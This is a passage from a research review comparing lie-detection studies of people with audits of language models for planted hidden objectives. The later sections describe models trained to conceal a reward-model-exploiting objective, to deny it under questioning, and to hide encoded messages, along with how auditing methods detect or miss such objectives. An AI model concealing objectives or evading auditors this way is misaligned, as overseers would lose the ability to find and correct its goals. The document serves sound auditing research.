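These results are reassuring only up to a point, because researchers built a new formula for each sample. Porter and ten Brinke have suggested that high-stakes lies may involve different signs, not just stronger ones. If so, a formula built for suspects and one built for students could work equally well on their own groups, but both could fail on the other group. Hartwig and Bond say that their analysis doesn't address this. An investigator who took a formula from the laboratory to a police station might find that its laboratory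 score was much too optimistic (a positive bias), even if lies were equally detectable in both places.

Comparing moderate motivation with none avoids some of these difficulties, since most of the lies in both groups came from experiments. The formulas did slightly worse with the motivated liars (an R of 0.48 versus 0.54, or about three points of accuracy before any correction). The difference could easily be chance, but leakage would produce the opposite result.

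### Police officers and the lies they know

The best evidence for the critics comes from studies of police officers. *Police Lie Detection Accuracy* (O'Sullivan, Frank and colleagues, 2009) covers 23 studies of 31 groups of officers in eight countries. Officers who judged high-stakes lies were significantly more accurate than those who judged low-stakes ones. Hartwig and Bond quote the paper as calling it a "mistaken conclusion" that lie detection accuracy is near chance.

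O'Sullivan and Frank compared different groups of officers who watched different videos, so the stakes may not have caused the gap. Their paper offers another explanation, which is that the lies in experiments often don't resemble the ones police meet in their work. An officer who has interviewed hundreds of suspects might do well with a recording of a suspect because the situation is familiar, however frightened the suspect is. The definition of high stakes is also loose. A lie qualified if it brought substantial rewards or punishments or if it was personally involving, and people can care deeply about a lie that has no consequences for them.

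Familiarity probably doesn't explain much of the gap. In *High stakes lies*, 70 police officers and 37 other people watched the same 36 videos from an extremely high-stakes real situation. The officers were right 72% of the time and the others 68%. Bond and DePaulo likewise found no advantage for experts in the 20 comparisons where experts and other people judged the same statements. If people without police experience can reach 68%, something in those recordings made the lies easier to recognise. It could have been leakage, what the speakers said, or how the researchers chose the cases.

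The number of officers can also make the evidence about liars look more extensive than it is. Several of the studies that O'Sullivan and Frank analysed come from Vrij, Samantha Mann and their colleagues, who used recordings of real suspects. If five groups of officers watch the same dozen suspects, and those suspects happen to be poor liars, all five groups will score well. Statistically, the results look like five separate confirmations, although they all depend on the same dozen people. Bond and DePaulo's synthesis has some of the same weakness, with 384 samples of judges but only 177 samples of speakers.

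It isn't obvious why O'Sullivan and Frank found a clear advantage for high stakes when Bond and DePaulo found none. Bond and DePaulo may have put everything from a small prize to a murder inquiry into a single category, which would dilute an effect that appears only when stakes are extreme. Or the advantage may come from only a few sets of recordings. A researcher could settle the question by counting each set of speakers once, however many officers had watched it.

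### Words without a comparison group

If DePaulo is right that pressure harms people's demeanour more than their wording, then verbal signs of lying should be about as strong in low-stakes studies as in high-stakes ones. A recent synthesis by Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021) seems at first to confirm this. It pooled studies of several things that coders can count in a statement. Complications are events that make a story less simple, such as failing to find a friend because he was waiting at another door. Common knowledge details are those anyone could supply without having been there. The synthesis also covered excuses for not giving information, such as saying that it all happened too fast to describe.

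Honest speakers mentioned more complications than liars. The difference was between 0.51 and 0.62 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which on its own would allow about 60% to 62% correct classification. Liars used more common knowledge details and excuses. According to the abstract, motivation didn't affect the results.

According to the method section, Vrij and Palena had planned to compare studies that gave participants an incentive with studies that didn't, but they left motivation out because every study had given one. The synthesis therefore provides no evidence on whether stakes change verbal signs, and it would be a mistake to cite the abstract as evidence that they don't. Even if the comparison had been possible, it would have been weak evidence about the effect of fear of prison, because the incentives they counted included university credits and small presents.

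### How published signs of lying become exaggerated

The critics can also point to a 2003 study by DePaulo's team of 158 possible signs of lying. According to Vrij and Palena, it found that the signs were more evident in motivated speakers. But most of the 158 had no relation to lying, and the rest were generally weak. Dividing the results by whether speakers were motivated also leaves few studies for each sign.

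Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, argues that many of the published effects are much too large. He used simulations to show how publication bias, low statistical power and small numbers of estimates could inflate them. Suppose, for example, that liars pause slightly more than honest people, by 0.2 standard deviations, and that many laboratories each test 30 liars and 30 honest speakers. With groups that small, a difference usually has to reach about 0.52 to be statistically significant, and most laboratories will find less than that. If only the significant results are published, the published effects will average about 0.64, more than three times the true value, even though no laboratory misreported its numbers.

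This inflation may be larger for high-stakes lies than for laboratory lies. Recordings of real high-stakes lies are scarce, so studies of them tend to have small samples, and only large differences reach significance in small samples. High-stakes lies would then seem to carry stronger signs than laboratory lies even if the signs were equally strong in both. The inflation would be worse in studies that test dozens of signs and report only those that reach significance.

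Luke's argument weakens the two large syntheses less. Bond and DePaulo included 73 unpublished documents, and judges in unpublished studies were about as accurate as judges in published ones (53.8% and 53.2%). Hartwig and Bond also found no difference between published and unpublished formulas, and no relation between a study's size and its result. Selection could still occur within a study, since an unpublished thesis can also report only the signs that worked. But human judges averaged only 54% correct, which leaves little room for inflation in those studies.

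### How large a bias the stakes could produce

In the experiments, the bias for unaided judges was about −2 points, where a negative number means that high-stakes lies are easier to catch. The comparison between studies gives an estimate nearer to zero, between −1.5 and +0.5. A small negative bias is therefore more likely than a positive one, and it is probably no more than a couple of points over the range of incentives that most researchers have studied. For formulas that researchers fit separately to each kind of lie, the estimate is also close to zero, but the data are compatible with anything from about −7 to +5.

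Defenders of the leakage hypothesis usually have a much larger effect in mind. For accuracy to rise from 54% to the 70% or so in the more successful police studies, the gap between lies and truths would have to become about five times as wide, and the incentives in experiments come nowhere near producing that. The effect could still be slight for a £50 prize and large when a speaker's freedom is at risk. Neither synthesis has enough cases of the second kind to rule this out for human judges. Researchers cannot ethically create such stakes, so they have to look for them in criminal cases, where they seldom have independent proof of who was lying.

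## What do lies from real cases show, and can their truth labels be trusted?

Criminal cases have stakes that experimenters can't create, and some come with a recording. When someone goes missing or dies violently, a relative may appeal to the public for help on camera, and occasionally that relative is the killer. *High stakes lies* used 36 of these appeals, collected from news and media sites in five countries. Its judges were 37 firearms officers, 33 detectives and 37 students. Before each clip, they received a short summary of what the public knew at the time, including the speaker's relationship to the victim. They skipped any case they recognised.

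In *Video killed the radio star?*, Evanoff, Porter and Black (2014) used 20 appeals of the same kind. They cut each one to the direct plea, which averaged 17 seconds, and gave 231 Canadian students the video with sound, the silent video, the sound alone or a transcript. They also mention an earlier study by Vrij and Mann, in which police officers did no better than chance at judging such appeals.

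Police interviews are another source. Mann, Vrij and Bull (2004), in *Detecting true lies*, asked 99 officers to judge suspects' statements in videotaped interviews. Carlucci, Compo and Zimmerman (2013), in *Lie Detection During High-Stakes Truths and Lies*, showed judges videos of routine traffic stops without the car search at the end, so the judges had to decide from the rest whether the driver was lying.

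| Material | Judges | Correct judgments | How the researchers decided who had lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 public appeals, 18 of them deceptive | 70 police officers, 37 students | 72% (police), 68% (students) | Criminal convictions, backed by other strong evidence |
| 20 public appeals, 10 of them deceptive | 231 students | 52.5% | Overwhelming evidence that the speaker was the killer |
| 54 clips of suspects | 99 police officers | 65% | Reliable witness statements and forensic evidence |
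| Traffic stops | Students and police officers | 63% (students), 60% (police) | Whether the search found incriminating evidence |

Most of these figures are well above the 54% typical of laboratory lies. *High stakes lies* lists five other studies of suspects with similar results, with accuracy between 64% and 72%. But the 64% comes from recordings of a single murderer. Bower reports in *Some police see through killer's lies* that the British officers who watched him didn't understand the language he was speaking. Some were consistently right, while others did about as well as guessing, or worse. Accuracy with one man may depend mostly on what he is like.

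### Why similar appeals gave different results

The two sets of appeals are the hardest results to reconcile. Students who watched with sound were right 68% of the time in *High stakes lies* and 51% in Evanoff's experiment. Police experience can't explain this gap, because both groups were undergraduates. Different standards of proof probably can't either, since *High stakes lies* took its criteria from the project that supplied Evanoff's videos and from Vrij and Mann's study of appeals.

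One team may by chance have collected speakers who were easier to read. Suppose the share of judges who read a speaker correctly has a standard deviation of 20 points across speakers. The standard error would then be 3.3 points for an average over 36 speakers, 4.5 points for an average over 20, and about 5.6 points for the difference between the two averages. A gap of 17 points would be about three standard errors, so chance could explain part of it but would be unlikely to explain all of it.

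The editing is a more promising explanation. Outside the direct plea, a relative might describe the last time he saw his wife or what he did when she failed to come home, and a false account of these events may sound wrong. Clip length doesn't seem to matter in itself. In *High stakes lies*, appeals ranged from under 20 seconds to over two minutes, and judges did about equally well on short and long ones (r = 0.11). But a short clip chosen by a news editor may still contain different material from one that keeps only the plea.

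The summaries may also have helped the judges. If most of the guilty speakers were husbands and most of the honest ones were parents, a judge could have scored well by distrusting husbands. But a plea often reveals the relationship too, so the summaries are at best a partial explanation. A researcher could test the effects of the summaries and the cuts by showing the same appeals to similar students with and without each.

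The format made little difference in Evanoff's experiment. Students who read a transcript were right 54% of the time, against 51% for those who had video and sound, and the difference wasn't significant. Transcript readers were more trusting, recognising 63% of the honest speakers but only 45% of the liars. If fear shows in the face and voice, readers should have done worse than viewers. However, the viewers were so close to chance that readers could hardly have done worse, and the authors calculate that their tests had low statistical power. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So!*, also found no significant effect of format when 246 people judged true and invented stories about bad experiences, although they note that earlier results are mixed.

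### Recognising a liar or recognising a killer

*High stakes lies* raises a further problem with the appeals. Every deceptive speaker had also been involved in a serious crime, and none of the honest speakers had. Because judges did no better with longer clips, the paper suggests that they may have been forming a quick overall impression of the type of person in front of them. A callous man might seem callous even when he is telling the truth. If judges were responding to that, they could have scored 68% or 72% without detecting any lies, and those scores would be little evidence of how well they could separate a killer's false statements from his true ones.

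The studies of suspects avoid this problem because they compare true and false statements by the same person. In *Why Professionals Fail to Catch Liars and How They Can Improve*, Vrij describes how his team chose such pairs for a related study of 16 suspects in murder, rape and arson cases. One suspect truthfully described in detail how he had helped to kill someone, and later lied by denying any involvement. The researchers tried to make the true and false statements as comparable as possible, but this pair shows how difficult that is. An officer who assumes that confessions are true and denials are false would judge both correctly without looking at the suspect.

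Officers do seem to gain something from the content of what suspects say. Mann, Vrij and Bull found that officers who mentioned cues in the suspect's story were more accurate, and those who mentioned looking away and fidgeting were less accurate. This fits the behaviour of the 16 suspects, who paused more and blinked less when they lied, and didn't show the nervousness that police manuals teach officers to look for. Vrij notes that people blink less when they are thinking hard and more when they are nervous. He suggests that suspects in serious cases have often dealt with the police before, which may make them calmer. If he is right, the fear that critics say is missing from laboratory studies may also be weak in many police interviews.

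### How the labels can be wrong

Researchers who label statements from criminal cases have to rely on what investigators and courts found. *High stakes lies* counted an appeal as deceptive if a court had convicted the speaker of involvement in the death (or, in one case, the kidnapping). It counted an appeal as honest if a court had convicted somebody else, or if the relative turned up with no sign of a crime. Because a verdict can be wrong, the researchers also required overwhelming evidence in each case.

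The truth labels for the traffic stops rest on a weaker test. A driver with nothing in the car may still have lied about where he was going, and a search can miss things. A driver whose passenger has hidden drugs under the seat may honestly say that there are none. If such labelling errors are unrelated to how people come across, they push measured accuracy towards 50%. For example, if 10% of the labels are wrong at random, judges who are right 70% of the time will appear to be right 66% of the time, since 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 30 = 66. Natural lies would then seem harder to catch than they are.

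Labelling mistakes can also raise measured accuracy. An innocent man might seem cold in a televised appeal, leading detectives to suspect him and jurors who have seen the appeal to convict him. If a researcher then labels his appeal deceptive, students who call him a liar because he seems cold are scored as correct. If two of the 18 deceptive appeals were like this, and 80% of judges called those two speakers liars, the mistake would add about three points to the overall accuracy. The demand for overwhelming evidence should make such cases rare, but laboratory studies avoid this risk because their labels don't depend on whether anybody found the speaker convincing.

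### The lies that nobody exposed

Even if every label were correct, the sample would leave out lies that worked. Researchers can classify an appeal as deceptive only if someone suspected the speaker, investigators found evidence against him and a court convicted him. If he was never a suspect, his appeal may be archived as a grieving husband's in an unsolved case, and researchers can't use it as an example of either honesty or deception.

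The missing lies distort the result if they are easier or harder to spot than the exposed ones. Imagine 100 people who have killed a relative and then appeal on television. Fifty are poor liars, and observers would catch 75% of them. The other fifty are good liars, and observers would catch 45% of them, or 60% of the whole group.

Detectives watch the appeals too. They become suspicious of the poor liars early, while there is still evidence to find, and eventually convict 40 of them, but only 10 of the good liars. A researcher who collects the proven cases therefore has 50 deceptive appeals. Observers catch 30 of the 40 poor liars and, on average, 4.5 of the 10 good ones, for a total of 34.5 out of 50, or 69%. That is nine points higher than the share they would catch among all the liars.

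If observers also recognise 60% of honest speakers, their overall accuracy appears to be 64.5% instead of 60%. If accuracy in the laboratory is 55%, the laboratory's bias then appears to be −9.5 points instead of −5, so almost half of the apparent bias comes from the missing liars.

This happens only if looking dishonest makes a conviction more likely. If detectives solved every case from phone records and DNA, and 25 people from each group were convicted, the sample would give the correct 60%. Nobody knows how close real investigations come to that. But there is reason to suspect some distortion, because detectives have to decide whose phone records to examine.

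Selection could also explain an odd result in *High stakes lies*. Most judges gave the right answer for 33 of the 36 appeals, and whenever at least 75% of them agreed, they were right. Levine had argued that people beat chance in experiments only because a few liars are transparent. The researchers conclude that this may not apply to high-stakes appeals, since nearly everyone in their sample showed some sign of whether they were lying. But if convincing killers are less likely to be convicted, a sample of proven cases would contain few liars who could fool a majority. Collections of known AI incidents could also contain few convincing lies, for a similar reason.

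### How people find out in everyday life

People don't usually discover lies by watching a stranger for 17 seconds. Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*, asked students in Salamanca to fill in an online form whenever they felt they had discovered that someone had lied to them face to face. Over ten weeks, 25 students reported 67 lies.

The students discovered 41 of the lies, or 61%, without suspecting anything beforehand. Of the 58 clues that revealed these lies, 83% had nothing to do with how the speaker behaved. The most common was physical or documentary evidence, followed by a conflict with something the student already knew, information from another person, and a confession. In one example from the paper, a man's girlfriend says she has to study all weekend, and a few days later he finds a photograph on Facebook of her dancing at a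 party on Saturday night.

When students already suspected a lie, about a third of the strategies they used to check it relied on the speaker's behaviour, but the strategies they found useful more often relied on something else. Time also helped, as they discovered only 43% of the lies within ten minutes, and a fifth took two days or more to discover.

The diary's truth labels are also uncertain, because nobody checked whether the 67 statements were lies. The students were very confident, with an average rating of 4.5 out of 5, but they could have been wrong. Confidence may also have affected which lies they reported. A student who finds a photograph that exposes a lie is sure enough to report it, but one who only thought her friend looked shifty might never be, even if she was right. The diary could therefore exaggerate the role of evidence compared with behaviour.

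Collecting only the lies that students discover misses most lies. Students discovered about one lie each every four weeks, counting the four who said they had discovered none. Sánchez and colleagues cite research in which students had almost seven social interactions a day that lasted ten minutes or more, or roughly 190 in four weeks. If only one in 20 of those contained a lie, each student would have heard nine or ten lies and noticed one.

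This low rate suggests one way in which experiments make detection look too easy. Judges in a laboratory know that some of the speakers are lying and consider the possibility every time, whereas in ordinary conversation it may never occur to them. Experiments also make detection look too hard, because judges can't ask a friend, wait a week or look for a photograph. Sánchez and colleagues cite eight experiments in which people judging only from the speaker's behaviour were right 57% of the time, while those who also had relevant background information were right 75% of the time.

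These limits concern the method of detection more than the lies. A judge with only a video might do as badly with a natural lie as with a sanctioned one. The 54% average is an estimate of what people can learn from watching and listening, not of the share of lies they eventually discover.

### When the motive gives the lie away

Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013), in *Overlooking the Obvious*, tested how much a judge can learn from knowing why a person might lie. They asked 32 students to describe on camera either their favourite or their least favourite high school course. Each student could claim to like it or to dislike it. One answer meant watching a clock for another 15 minutes, and the other let the student leave at once. The answer that let them leave was true for half the students and a lie for the other half. All 32 students gave that answer.

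Other students then judged who had lied. They were right 97% of the time when they saw only the instructions and 51% of the time when they saw only silent video of the speakers. When judges saw the instructions and then the silent video, accuracy fell to 76%, apparently because the speaker's manner changed their minds. In an earlier experiment with sound, judges who saw both were right 99% of the time, so the video did no harm when they could hear what the speaker was claiming.

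The students had permission to lie and very little at stake, yet their lies could be detected almost perfectly. Knowing the motive improved detection by 46 points compared with watching silent video, while raising the stakes improved it by about two points in the experiments on motivation.

The 97% depends on an incentive that worked on everybody. Bond and colleagues say that such complete compliance is probably uncommon in real life, where some people will refuse to lie and others will lie for reasons an observer can't see. In many serious cases, motive doesn't help. Their example is a man on trial for murder, who has an equally strong reason to deny it whether he is guilty or innocent. The same is true of a husband who appeals for his missing wife. But motive can make a suspect's confession more believable than his denial, because few people falsely admit to a killing. This may explain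 some of the accuracy in the police studies.

### Half lies, half truths

Experimenters usually show judges equal numbers of lies and truths. *High stakes lies* and Evanoff's experiment did the same with real appeals, so the 50% rate of lying was the researchers' choice. Nobody knows what share of relatives who appeal on television are guilty. In everyday life, surveys suggest that people tell one or two lies a day on average, and that a few people tell a large share of them.

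The mix of lies and truths matters to anyone who acts on a judgment. Suppose that officers are right 72% of the time about liars and about honest speakers alike. If half of all appeals are deceptive, 72% of the people they accuse will be lying. If only 100 out of 1,000 appeals are deceptive, the officers will catch 72 liars and wrongly accuse 252 of the 900 honest speakers, so only 22% of the people they accuse will be lying. Their overall accuracy is still 72%. Someone who believed every speaker would be right 90% of the time but would catch no liars.

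People don't adjust well to the proportion of lies even when they know it. Bond and colleagues describe an experiment in which judges were told in advance that no more than a third of the statements would be false. They could have been right at least 67% of the time by calling every statement true, but they called many of them lies and were right less than 60% of the time.

Overall accuracy can therefore differ between a laboratory and a police station just because the proportion of lies differs. The judges in Bond and DePaulo's synthesis judged truths correctly more often than lies. If only one statement in 20 had been a lie, they would have scored almost 61% overall instead of 54%, without being any better at detecting lies. A fair comparison between laboratory lies and real ones has to use the separate accuracy rates for lies and truths, or a measure such as d′ that combines them without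 depending on the proportion of lies.

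## Does fine-tuning leave traces that give a planted objective away?

Researchers who plant an objective in a model know that it is there, but the training may also change the model in ways that help an auditor find it. If natural objectives don't leave the same traces, tests on planted ones make detection look easier than it is, which is a positive bias.

### An auditing game with four teams

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes a game in which a red team planted an objective in a language model and four blue teams of human auditors tried to identify it.

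The objective concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. A chatbot can learn to exploit flaws in a reward model to get higher scores. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the red team's model learned to exploit a series of fictional flaws. To invent an example, it might have learned that reward models overrate any poem with a bird in it, and put birds in its poems. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) adds that the red team combined synthetic document fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for what it does instead of giving it texts to imitate. The red team also trained the model not to reveal the objective.

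The blue teams did not know what the objective was. Their methods included questioning the model, using interpretability tools and analysing the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team that had none failed.

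Four teams are too few for a reliable success rate. Three successes out of four are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 99%, and all four teams examined the same model, so the results may not hold for others. The single failure also doesn't prove that the data made the difference, because the teams may have differed in skill or in what else they could use.

If the data did matter that much, the result depends heavily on how the red team planted the objective. The planted claims are written out in the synthetic documents, so an auditor who searches the data for something odd may find the answer there. A natural objective probably has no such documents. If a real reward model overrated flattery, an auditor would have to notice that the highest-scoring answers were flattering and work out what the model had learned from them. For auditors who can read the training data, detection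 was probably easier in the game than it would be with a natural objective.

Other features of the game made the planted objective harder to find. The model had been trained to conceal it, whereas a model that picks up a bad habit by accident may not have been. In a test reported in *Split Personality Training*, an open copy of the game's model never admitted under baseline questioning to exploiting reward models. The fictional flaws also make the model's answers uninformative to an outsider, since a poem with a bird in it looks normal. Flattery is easier to recognise because people already know that chatbots do it. An auditor who could only talk to the model might therefore find this planted objective harder to detect than a natural one.

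### Knowing that there is something to find

Anyone who joins an auditing game has good reason to think the model is hiding something, and Sheshadri and colleagues told their auditing agent this directly. A developer who examines a new model before release doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

This can change the result even with the same model and tools, because it affects how long people keep looking. Suppose each hour of work has a 10% chance of uncovering an objective that is there. A team that is sure the objective exists might search for 20 hours and have an 88% chance of finding it, while a team that thinks an objective is unlikely might stop after five hours, with a 41% chance.

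Knowing that a model has a planted objective also affects what auditors do with weak evidence. Most models have some odd habits, and an auditor with this knowledge can reasonably treat the oddest one as the answer. In an ordinary audit, the same reasoning could produce a false alarm. If every model in a test has a planted objective, the test can't show how often this would happen. Experiments on lying include honest speakers, so researchers can count how often judges wrongly accuse them. To do the same for audits, researchers would have to include unaltered models and let auditors report that they found nothing.

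### Subtracting one model from another

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* provides stronger evidence that planting an objective itself leaves traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues used a form of model diffing they call the Activation Difference Lens.

They run the original model and the altered one on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text, which have nothing to do with the planted objective. For each of the first five tokens, they record the activations at the middle layer of both models, subtract the original's from the altered model's, and average the result over all the texts:

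δⱼ = average of (h_altered,ⱼ − h_original,ⱼ),

where h stands for the activations and j for the position of the token. Averaging removes most of what depends on the particular text. What remains is a change that fine-tuning has made everywhere, even where it is irrelevant.

The next step is to turn δ into words, which the logit lens can do, though Patchscope worked better. In Patchscope, the researchers give the fine-tuned model a prompt in which a few unrelated words each appear twice, so that the model tends to repeat whatever comes next. They then replace the activations at the last position with a scaled copy of δ and see which words the model predicts. For a model trained on false baking tips, the words included "Culinary" and "masterful". For one trained on risky financial advice, they included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Depending on the model, between 20% and 80% of the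 top 20 tokens at the most informative position related to the fine-tuning.

Finally, they steer the altered model with δ, as strongly as they can without making the text incoherent. This exaggerates whatever fine-tuning added. When they asked a model trained to love cats for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began writing about a cosy coffee for cat lovers.

They tried this on 33 model organisms, built from seven models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters.

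| Kind of organism | Number | What the training put in |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | 20 | One of five sets of false facts, for example about baking or Roman concrete |
| Emergent misalignment | 6 | Bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports, which led to wider misbehaviour |
| Subliminal learning | 1 | A love of cats, acquired from sequences of numbers |
| Taboo | 6 | A secret word that the model hints at but won't say |

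The cat model is the most surprising case because its training data consisted only of numbers, yet the difference decoded into words about cats. At least in that model, the trace reflected what the model had acquired, not just what its training texts were about.

### What the agent found

To check that they weren't reading too much into the words, Minder and colleagues gave the results to an AI agent based on GPT-5. The agent received the decoded words and 20 pairs of answers, with one steered answer in each pair. It could also ask the original and altered models together a limited number of questions. A competing agent got ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts and could also question both models, but it never saw the differences. Another model graded each agent's final description from 1 to 5.

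| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without the differences | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent that had the activation differences did better without asking any questions than the other agent did with 50. Both agents could compare the two models' answers, so the advantage must have come from the activations.

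The 91% needs careful interpretation because a grade of 2 requires only the general idea, which for a false-fact model means the topic. Higher grades require specific false claims. An auditor could find out that a model had learned about baking cakes without finding out that it now recommends 450°F instead of 350°F. The topic would still be a valuable lead, because the auditor would know what to ask about.

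Minder and colleagues also claim that the differences made the agent over 30 times better at identifying details, which appears to come from comparing 30% with 1%. That ratio is unstable because 1% of 33 organisms is less than one organism. In a single run with GPT-5 Chat, a weaker model, the equivalent figures were 60% and 6%, a tenfold improvement. The weaker agent recognised the general idea in 97% of organisms with the differences and only 12% without them. Using a weaker model therefore hurt the agent that had to ask good questions, but not the one that could read the answer from the activations.

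The agent had some of the same advance knowledge as a blue team. It got no hint about the subject, but its instructions were to identify a fine-tuning objective, with a warning that some behaviours might be subtle or hidden. It therefore never had to decide whether anyone had altered the model.

### Why narrow data leaves a constant signal

Fine-tuning adjusts a model to predict its training texts better. If every text is about cake, the model can improve its predictions through a constant bias towards cake, present even before it has read anything that suggests the subject. This bias would be a mistake in ordinary use, but nothing in the training data penalises it, so it persists when the model reads the opening words of an unrelated web page. Minder and colleagues regard this as a kind of overfitting, in which the model adapts to a peculiarity of its training data that doesn't hold elsewhere.

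They tested the explanation by removing the lean and measuring how well the model then predicted text. In the altered model, they replaced

h_altered with h_altered − P(h_altered − h_original),

where P picks out the part of the change that lies along δ. This returns the activations to their original values in that one direction and leaves everything else alone. If the explanation is right, the model should become worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents and better at predicting ordinary text.

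All three models became worse on the fine-tuning documents. Two of them, from the Qwen and Llama families, also improved on ordinary web text. The third, a Gemma model, got slightly worse on web text, but by about as much as when the researchers replaced activations in other directions. They think fine-tuning changed this model so much that restoring any part of the original disrupted it. The results support overfitting as the explanation in two models and leave it uncertain in the third.

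### Diluting the training data

If a constant lean develops because training doesn't penalize it, adding unrelated training data should discourage it. A model trained on web pages as well as cake documents predicts text better if it leans toward cake only when the context suggests cake. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents about each false fact and added between 4,000 and 80,000 samples of web text.

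Mixing in a tenth as much web text as planted material was enough to weaken the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent achieved an average grade above 2. In one model, though, some relevant words remained even with twice as much web text as planted material.

The traces may have faded partly because the planted beliefs were weaker. With only a tenth of added text, the Llama model's traces fell to the level of an unaltered model's, but it also adopted the false facts less fully. The other two models showed a milder version of the same trade-off. Using fewer documents also made the traces fainter and the beliefs weaker. An auditor may therefore fail on a diluted model because the belief is better hidden, weaker, or both.

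Diluting the training data with unrelated conversations barely changed the behaviour of the models trained on bad advice. They still gave misaligned answers, but their traces became weaker. Even then, an agent with the differences outperformed the best agent without them. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while making sure that the model still learns the objective. However, later researchers have found that dilution doesn't reliably help and that some organisms show no such trace to begin with.

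### When there is no "before"

Subtraction requires a copy of the model from before the change. Researchers who plant an objective always have one, because they started from it. For a natural objective, there may be no earlier copy that allows a clean comparison. The objective could develop gradually during post-training, along with everything else the model learns, or during pretraining, before which there is only an untrained network. Outside auditors may also lack access to earlier versions the developer has kept.

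An imperfect "before" model can be good enough when the planting is narrow. Minder and colleagues repeated the test with five false facts in two models, but this time they subtracted the base model, which had no post-training. The difference then included the effects of all the chatbot training as well as the planted facts, yet the agent did about as well as in the original test. In one Gemma model, the lean was so strong that they could read relevant words from the altered model without subtracting anything.

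Ordinary chat training left far fewer readable traces. When the researchers compared the base and chat versions of three models, they found no clear trace of the training except seven Chinese tokens at one position in one model. They didn't have the developers' training data and used another collection of conversations instead, so they may have missed more specific traces.

They also examined three image-reading models that other researchers had adapted to biomedical, food or satellite images. This training was narrower than chat training but more varied than a set of documents about one false fact, and the traces were faint. Even so, an agent that saw the differences and asked the models no questions did better than one that had 50 questions but didn't see the differences. When the agent that saw the differences also had five questions, it did no better than the agents that didn't see them.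 It couldn't send images, so it described pictures in words and asked both models about them, which distracted it from what it had already noticed.

These comparisons suggest that planted objectives make this particular method look too good, but they don't show by how much. Chat training isn't an unintended objective, and failing to find a trace of it doesn't mean that an unintended objective would leave none. Some unintended objectives might come from training as narrow as a model organism's. For example, a hospital that fine-tuned a model only on its own records could give it both an unwanted bias and a strong trace. The size of the overestimate depends on how unintended objectives usually arise.

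### Whether planted beliefs resemble real ones

The traces show that fine-tuning keeps a topic active inside the model, but not whether the model treats the planted content differently from what it learned in ordinary training. Slocum and colleagues tested this by implanting 24 false facts of varying plausibility, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They looked for what they call belief depth, meaning that a model uses the fact in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents true statements.

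Models trained on synthetic documents mostly passed the first two tests. A model taught the false cake temperature used it in code for a smart oven, and the belief also affected its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Telling models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer according to what they really believed reduced the false answers only slightly. Most of the beliefs also survived a four-turn debate with another AI model that pointed out contradictions. Models that had only read the false facts in a prompt gave them up much more often.

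The least plausible planted facts were fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law applied it to physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text. An auditor could expose a belief like that by challenging it. Challenges usually fail when the planted fact is plausible, so they give the auditor no special advantage in detecting such beliefs.

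For the internal test, Slocum and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers meant to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. A probe trained on general knowledge mostly classified the implanted facts as true and the facts they had replaced as false. The researchers then tried a harder test on a smaller Llama model, implanting 20 false facts and 20 true ones and adding 20 facts that needed no implanting. For each of the 60 facts, they trained a probe on the other 59 and tested it on that one. These probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events that could plausibly have happened.

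The probe detected implanted false facts about earlier events more easily when the implanted true facts were left out of its training data. Presumably it could then use any sign of synthetic training as a sign of falsehood, because none of its examples were both synthetic and true. This suggests that fine-tuning leaves a mark on planted beliefs that is unrelated to whether the model accepts them. Learning to recognise that mark would help an auditor with model organisms but not with beliefs that arose naturally.

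A deeply held belief can also come up too often. With the simplest version of the training, models brought up the planted topic when asked distantly related questions. They sometimes named it when asked what false information they had recently learned, but they did so about as often when asked for true information. They named it because the topic was prominent, not because they recognised the belief as false. Adding an equal amount of web text reduced the effect. So did starting every synthetic document with a short tag, which taught the model to produce such material mainly after the tag. Even then, the models mentioned the topic somewhat more often than the original model did. Slocum and colleagues warn that this prominence could make auditing games "artificially easy", and cite the game that Marks and Treutlein ran.

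Asking models whether they had any surprising or unconventional beliefs was especially effective, and they often answered with the planted fact. The synthetic documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, probably because the AI that wrote them treated the false facts as remarkable. Slocum and colleagues advise people who build models for auditing games to check whether questions like this expose the planted facts, and to make sure the documents don't present those facts as unexpected. Their results cover factual beliefs and leave open whether the same holds for goals and values.

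## Does the way an objective is planted change how easily it is found?

If fine-tuning leaves traces that help auditors, planting the same objective in a different way should change how easily it is found. Researchers have tested this by changing the training recipe while keeping the behaviour the same. Large differences in how easily the objective is found make it risky to generalise from any one recipe, because two recipes with very different results can't both match what happens when an objective arises by accident.

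### Fourteen behaviours planted four ways

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of AuditBench's 14 behaviours in Llama in four ways, combining two teaching methods (example conversations or documents) with two kinds of training against confession. One kind gave the models cleaned-up replies to imitate. The other, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many ordinary answers, while others have narrow triggers. For example, one model hides encoded messages about AI welfare in its output only when it believes it is generating training data.

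The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, and investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and cleaned-up replies, but in only 22.2% of runs on models trained with conversations and KTO. Both groups had the same behaviours, so the 29-point gap comes from the training.

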